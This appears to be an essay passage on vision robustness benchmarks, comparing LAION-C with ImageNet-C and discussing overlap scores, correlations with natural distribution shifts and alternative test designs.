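A distortion may predict a natural shift when both damage the same features, but it is hard to guess which features those are. Results on Vertical Lines might predict results on drawings, for example, and results on Stickers might predict results on partly hidden objects. In a test on clothing photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues tried an augmentation that deletes rectangles, which ought to prepare a network for hidden clothes. It raised the score on heavily hidden items from 41.2 to 42.6 (higher is better). Repainting the training pictures in artistic styles,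 which hides nothing, raised it slightly more, to 43.2.

Results from real roads also suggest that judging by eye can mislead. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) studied models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes pictures with ImageNet-C's distortions at level 3, and on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. For each class, they divided the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area the two covered, then averaged over classes to get the score.

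| Artificial distortion | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Performance on artificial snow predicts performance in real snow well, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that the two look different to a person. Performance on frost, made by laying a picture of ice over the scene, predicts performance in real fog better than performance on artificial fog does. A distortion can therefore be informative without looking realistic, which gives some support to LAION-C. The low figure for brightness is easier to explain, because ImageNet-C's brightness distortion makes pictures lighter and night makes them darker.

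These correlations compare raw scores, so they don't separate robustness from general quality as Taori's method does. A better segmentation model will tend to do better in both artificial and real snow. General quality can't be the only factor, or fog would correlate as strongly as snow, but it may account for much of the 0.759. The models also weren't trained on web-scale data. The Cityscapes photographs presumably contained little fog, so artificial and real fog were both fairly new to these models, whereas a web-trained model would be familiar with both.

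### Measuring whether two distortions test the same thing

If robustness to one distortion brings robustness to another, a benchmark gains little by including both. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a way to measure this. They train three copies of a network: one on clean pictures only (the standard network), one with distortion c₁ added to half the pictures in each batch, and one with c₂ added in the same way. They then test each copy on clean pictures and on both distortions. Write $R_c^m$ for network m's accuracy under distortion c, divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. The overlapping score is

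$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

where m₁ trained on c₁, m₂ trained on c₂, and "std" is the standard network. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other distortion with the benefit of training on the distortion itself.

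In an invented example, the standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy under c₂. Training on c₂ raises this to 90%, a gain of 40 points, and training on c₁ raises it to 60%, a gain of 10 points, so the first fraction is 10/40. If the second fraction is also 10/40, the score is 0.25. The score is 1 for identical distortions and 0 when training on one doesn't improve accuracy under the other.

ImageNet-C's noises and blurs overlap a lot with one another, while brightness overlaps much less with the rest. A method that reduces errors on noise and blur can therefore improve the average score considerably while helping little with changes in lighting. Four methods known for their ImageNet-C results lowered the mean corruption error by 10 to 22 points on the eight most overlapping distortions, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven.

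The researchers also found two distortions that had no overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints over the edges of the picture, and "obstruction" puts a plain square somewhere on it. Three of the four methods made a ResNet-50 worse on both. DeepAugment, for example, raised the corruption error for obstruction from 63% to 72%. A method that helps with one set of distortions can thus hurt on another, as the objection to LAION-C supposes. The result also supports adding distortions like Stickers and Geometric Shapes to a benchmark, since ImageNet-C gives little information about how models handle covered objects.

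Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used the score to build better benchmarks in a second paper, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They computed it for every pair among 40 distortions, which gave each distortion a list of 40 numbers. A clustering program then sorted the lists into six categories, five of which roughly match spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour.

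They then drew thousands of random benchmarks with equal numbers of distortions from each chosen category. For 21 models, they compared the average drop in accuracy on each benchmark with the drop on five natural datasets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Benchmark | Categories | Distortions | Average correlation with natural sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 6 | 0.668 |
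| Random | 3 | 6 | 0.694 |
| Random | 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| Random | 4 | 12 | 0.720 |
| Random | 6 | 12 | 0.740 |
| Random | 6 | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | not balanced | 15 | 0.702 |

Variety helped even when the number of distortions stayed the same. Balance also helped. When the researchers made the 12-distortion benchmarks less balanced, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. Their explanation is that a natural shift usually changes many things at once, such as background, resolution and viewpoint, so a broad test is more likely to cover them.

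However, the improvement over ImageNet-C is small. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.89, although the comparison between benchmarks is somewhat more reliable than that because they all used the same models. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C had the higher correlation, at 0.857 compared with 0.785 for the best group of random benchmarks.

That 0.857 looks hard to reconcile with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for nearly the same comparison. The two figures probably differ because Laugros and colleagues measured robustness by the plain loss of accuracy. A model with high ordinary accuracy usually loses less both on ImageNet-V2 and under distortion, so the two losses correlate even if neither test measures anything beyond ordinary accuracy. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that their models had comparable accuracy on ordinary images, but the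 models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network pretrained on hashtagged photographs, and they include an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 makes errors on 46.2% of clean ImageNet pictures, about twice as many as a normal ResNet-50.

Across the 21 models in LAION-C, robustness to two distortions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories. LAION-C computed these correlations only to check its categories, but they may be its most relevant result here. If this pattern holds more widely, a model's score on one strange distortion is almost no help in predicting how it will handle a different kind, and only a varied set of distortions can serve as a proxy for natural images.

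LAION-C's six distortions may amount to only three categories, because Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched rank the models almost identically, and Stickers and Geometric Shapes both cover the object. Computing overlap scores for these six distortions and ImageNet-C's 15 would test this, and would require training 22 small networks. The first overlap study trained 30 in two weeks on one graphics card.

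### What the agreement between LAION-C and ImageNet-C means

The Kendall's τ of 0.66 between LAION-C and ImageNet-C comes from taking every pair among the 40 models and checking whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. If C pairs agree and D disagree, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C}{C+D}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Forty models make 780 pairs, so about 647 of them (83%) keep their order and 133 swap.

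Li and colleagues emphasise the swaps in rank, which they take as a sign that LAION-C reveals weaknesses that ImageNet-C misses. Some swaps probably do reflect such weaknesses, but in others, nearly equal models will have changed places by chance. The researchers also left out every model below 60% on ImageNet-C and added top performers from a public leaderboard. Narrowing the range of models like this usually lowers a rank correlation, so τ would probably be higher over a wider range.

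One could instead emphasise the 83% and treat it as support for LAION-C, since it puts models in roughly the order that an accepted benchmark does. But ImageNet-C isn't a natural test set, and correlations don't pass reliably from one test to the next. Suppose LAION-C had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.7 with ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-C had one of 0.7 with accuracy on unusual photographs. The correlation r between LAION-C and those photographs would then only have to satisfy

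$$0.7^2-(1-0.7^2)\ \le\ r\ \le\ 0.7^2+(1-0.7^2)$$

which allows anything from −0.02 to 1.

The 83% might also mean that ImageNet-C is still useful for web-trained models. If exposure to fog and blur had badly skewed its rankings, a benchmark with new distortions should rank models quite differently. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but only if the agreement comes from robustness and not from something simpler that raises every score.

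Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs seems to predict a model's rank on LAION-C about as well as accuracy on ImageNet-C does. Li and colleagues list both ImageNet and LAION-C accuracy for 16 models. Two pairs tie on ImageNet, and 110 of the other 118 have the same order on both, which gives a τ of about 0.86. The 16 include several old, weak networks. Among the ten models with at least 85% on ImageNet, 38 of 44 untied pairs agree, for a τ of about 0.73. The comparison with ImageNet-C's τ of 0.66 is rough because the sets of models differ.

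The simplest explanation for the agreement is therefore that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Model size probably contributes, but it isn't the only factor. In the comparison by Zimmerli and colleagues, some of the best results came from DINOv2, a family of models trained on carefully selected images. A τ of 0.66 doesn't validate LAION-C or resolve the problems with ImageNet-C.

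LAION-C could still be informative about models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy. ConvNeXt-B and BEiT-v2-L get 87.6% and 87.4% on ImageNet, but 42.3% and 47.7% on LAION-C. To find out whether such differences also appear on natural images, an evaluator could compute each model's effective robustness on LAION-C and on sets such as ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, then correlate the two across dozens of web-trained models. This would require no new training and would test the benchmark's usefulness much more directly than a comparison with ImageNet-C.

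### Making the distortions more realistic

A designer who finds mosaics too remote from practice can move in the other direction and make ordinary distortions more faithful. 3D Common Corruptions, which extends the approach of ImageNet-C, uses the three-dimensional layout of the scene. Fog shows why this matters. In real fog, a point at distance d whose own colour is J appears with roughly the colour

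$$I=Je^{-kd}+A\,(1-e^{-kd})$$

where A is the colour of the fog and k its density. A nearby dog stays clear while the trees behind it fade. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance and covers the dog as thickly as the trees, which may be one reason why artificial fog predicted real fog so poorly in the road study.

Scene-based distortions keep adjustable strengths and known labels, but they need an estimate of the distance to every pixel, and errors in that estimate can produce fog in the wrong places. A larger problem is that the better an algorithm imitates real fog, the less novel its images are, because they resemble foggy photographs already on the web. A model may then do well because it was trained on many such photographs. That is fine for the harbour company, which only wants to know whether the model will find its boats, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle inputs that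 nobody foresaw.

### Selecting difficult photographs

Another option is to select hard photographs without distorting them. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a person can check their labels.

Choosing test images because one model gets them wrong, as ImageNet-A did with a ResNet-50, measures the weaknesses of that model. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for better models each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Scores also rose quickly on Swag, a language test filtered in the same way. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, compared with 85% for a human expert, and a new model reached 86% two months later. LAION-C may have some of this problem too, since its designers picked distortions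 that models did poorly on and used ViT-B to help set the highest distortion levels.

Selected photographs also give the designer little control. They have no intensity levels, and a failure could be due to an odd angle, a tiny object or a misleading background. Since they come from the web, they or similar images can turn up in a web-scale training set. Hendrycks and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet-R. Pretraining on a billion Instagram photographs reduced a large network's error rate on it from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has a lot of artwork, so they couldn't tell whether the renditions were a new kind of picture for that network.

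### Changing the training set instead of the test

The remaining design removes pictures like the test pictures from the training data, instead of looking for test pictures that a web-trained model hasn't seen. Ordinary sketches, for example, are OOD again for a model trained on LAION-Natural, the subset of LAION without drawings. The test pictures are then both real and new in a known respect. Neither LAION-C nor ImageNet-C can offer both for web-scale models.

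Filtering the training data lets an evaluator test only models trained on the filtered set. The method can show how training on natural photographs affects the recognition of sketches, but it can't show whether a buyer should trust GPT-4o. It is also expensive, and the filter has to remove nearly every image it is meant to exclude.

Computer-generated pictures mostly lack noise and blur, so training sets made from them are, by accident, close to sets filtered to remove both. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) tested models trained on such pictures. Under shot noise, a CLIP model trained on real pictures kept 65% of its clean accuracy, while one trained on generated pictures kept 36%. The second model's lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap. SynCLR, also trained on generated pictures, matches a normal ResNet-50 on clean photographs (80.5% against 80.1%) but falls to 43.2%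 under shot noise, compared with 56.3% for the ResNet-50.

The paper attributes this to the noise and blur in real training data, which fits the exposure argument against ImageNet-C. Other differences between the models surely matter too. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of real pictures, yet it kept only 51% of its accuracy under shot noise, slightly less than SynCLR's 54%.

Models like these could also be used to test LAION-C's main claim directly. Researchers could train twenty models of different designs on pictures without blur, so that blur would be new to them, then measure their accuracy on LAION-C and on real blurry photographs. If LAION-C scores helped predict which models did best on the blurry photographs, even after accounting for ordinary accuracy, then mosaics and stickers would have worked as a proxy for an unseen natural distortion in at least one case.
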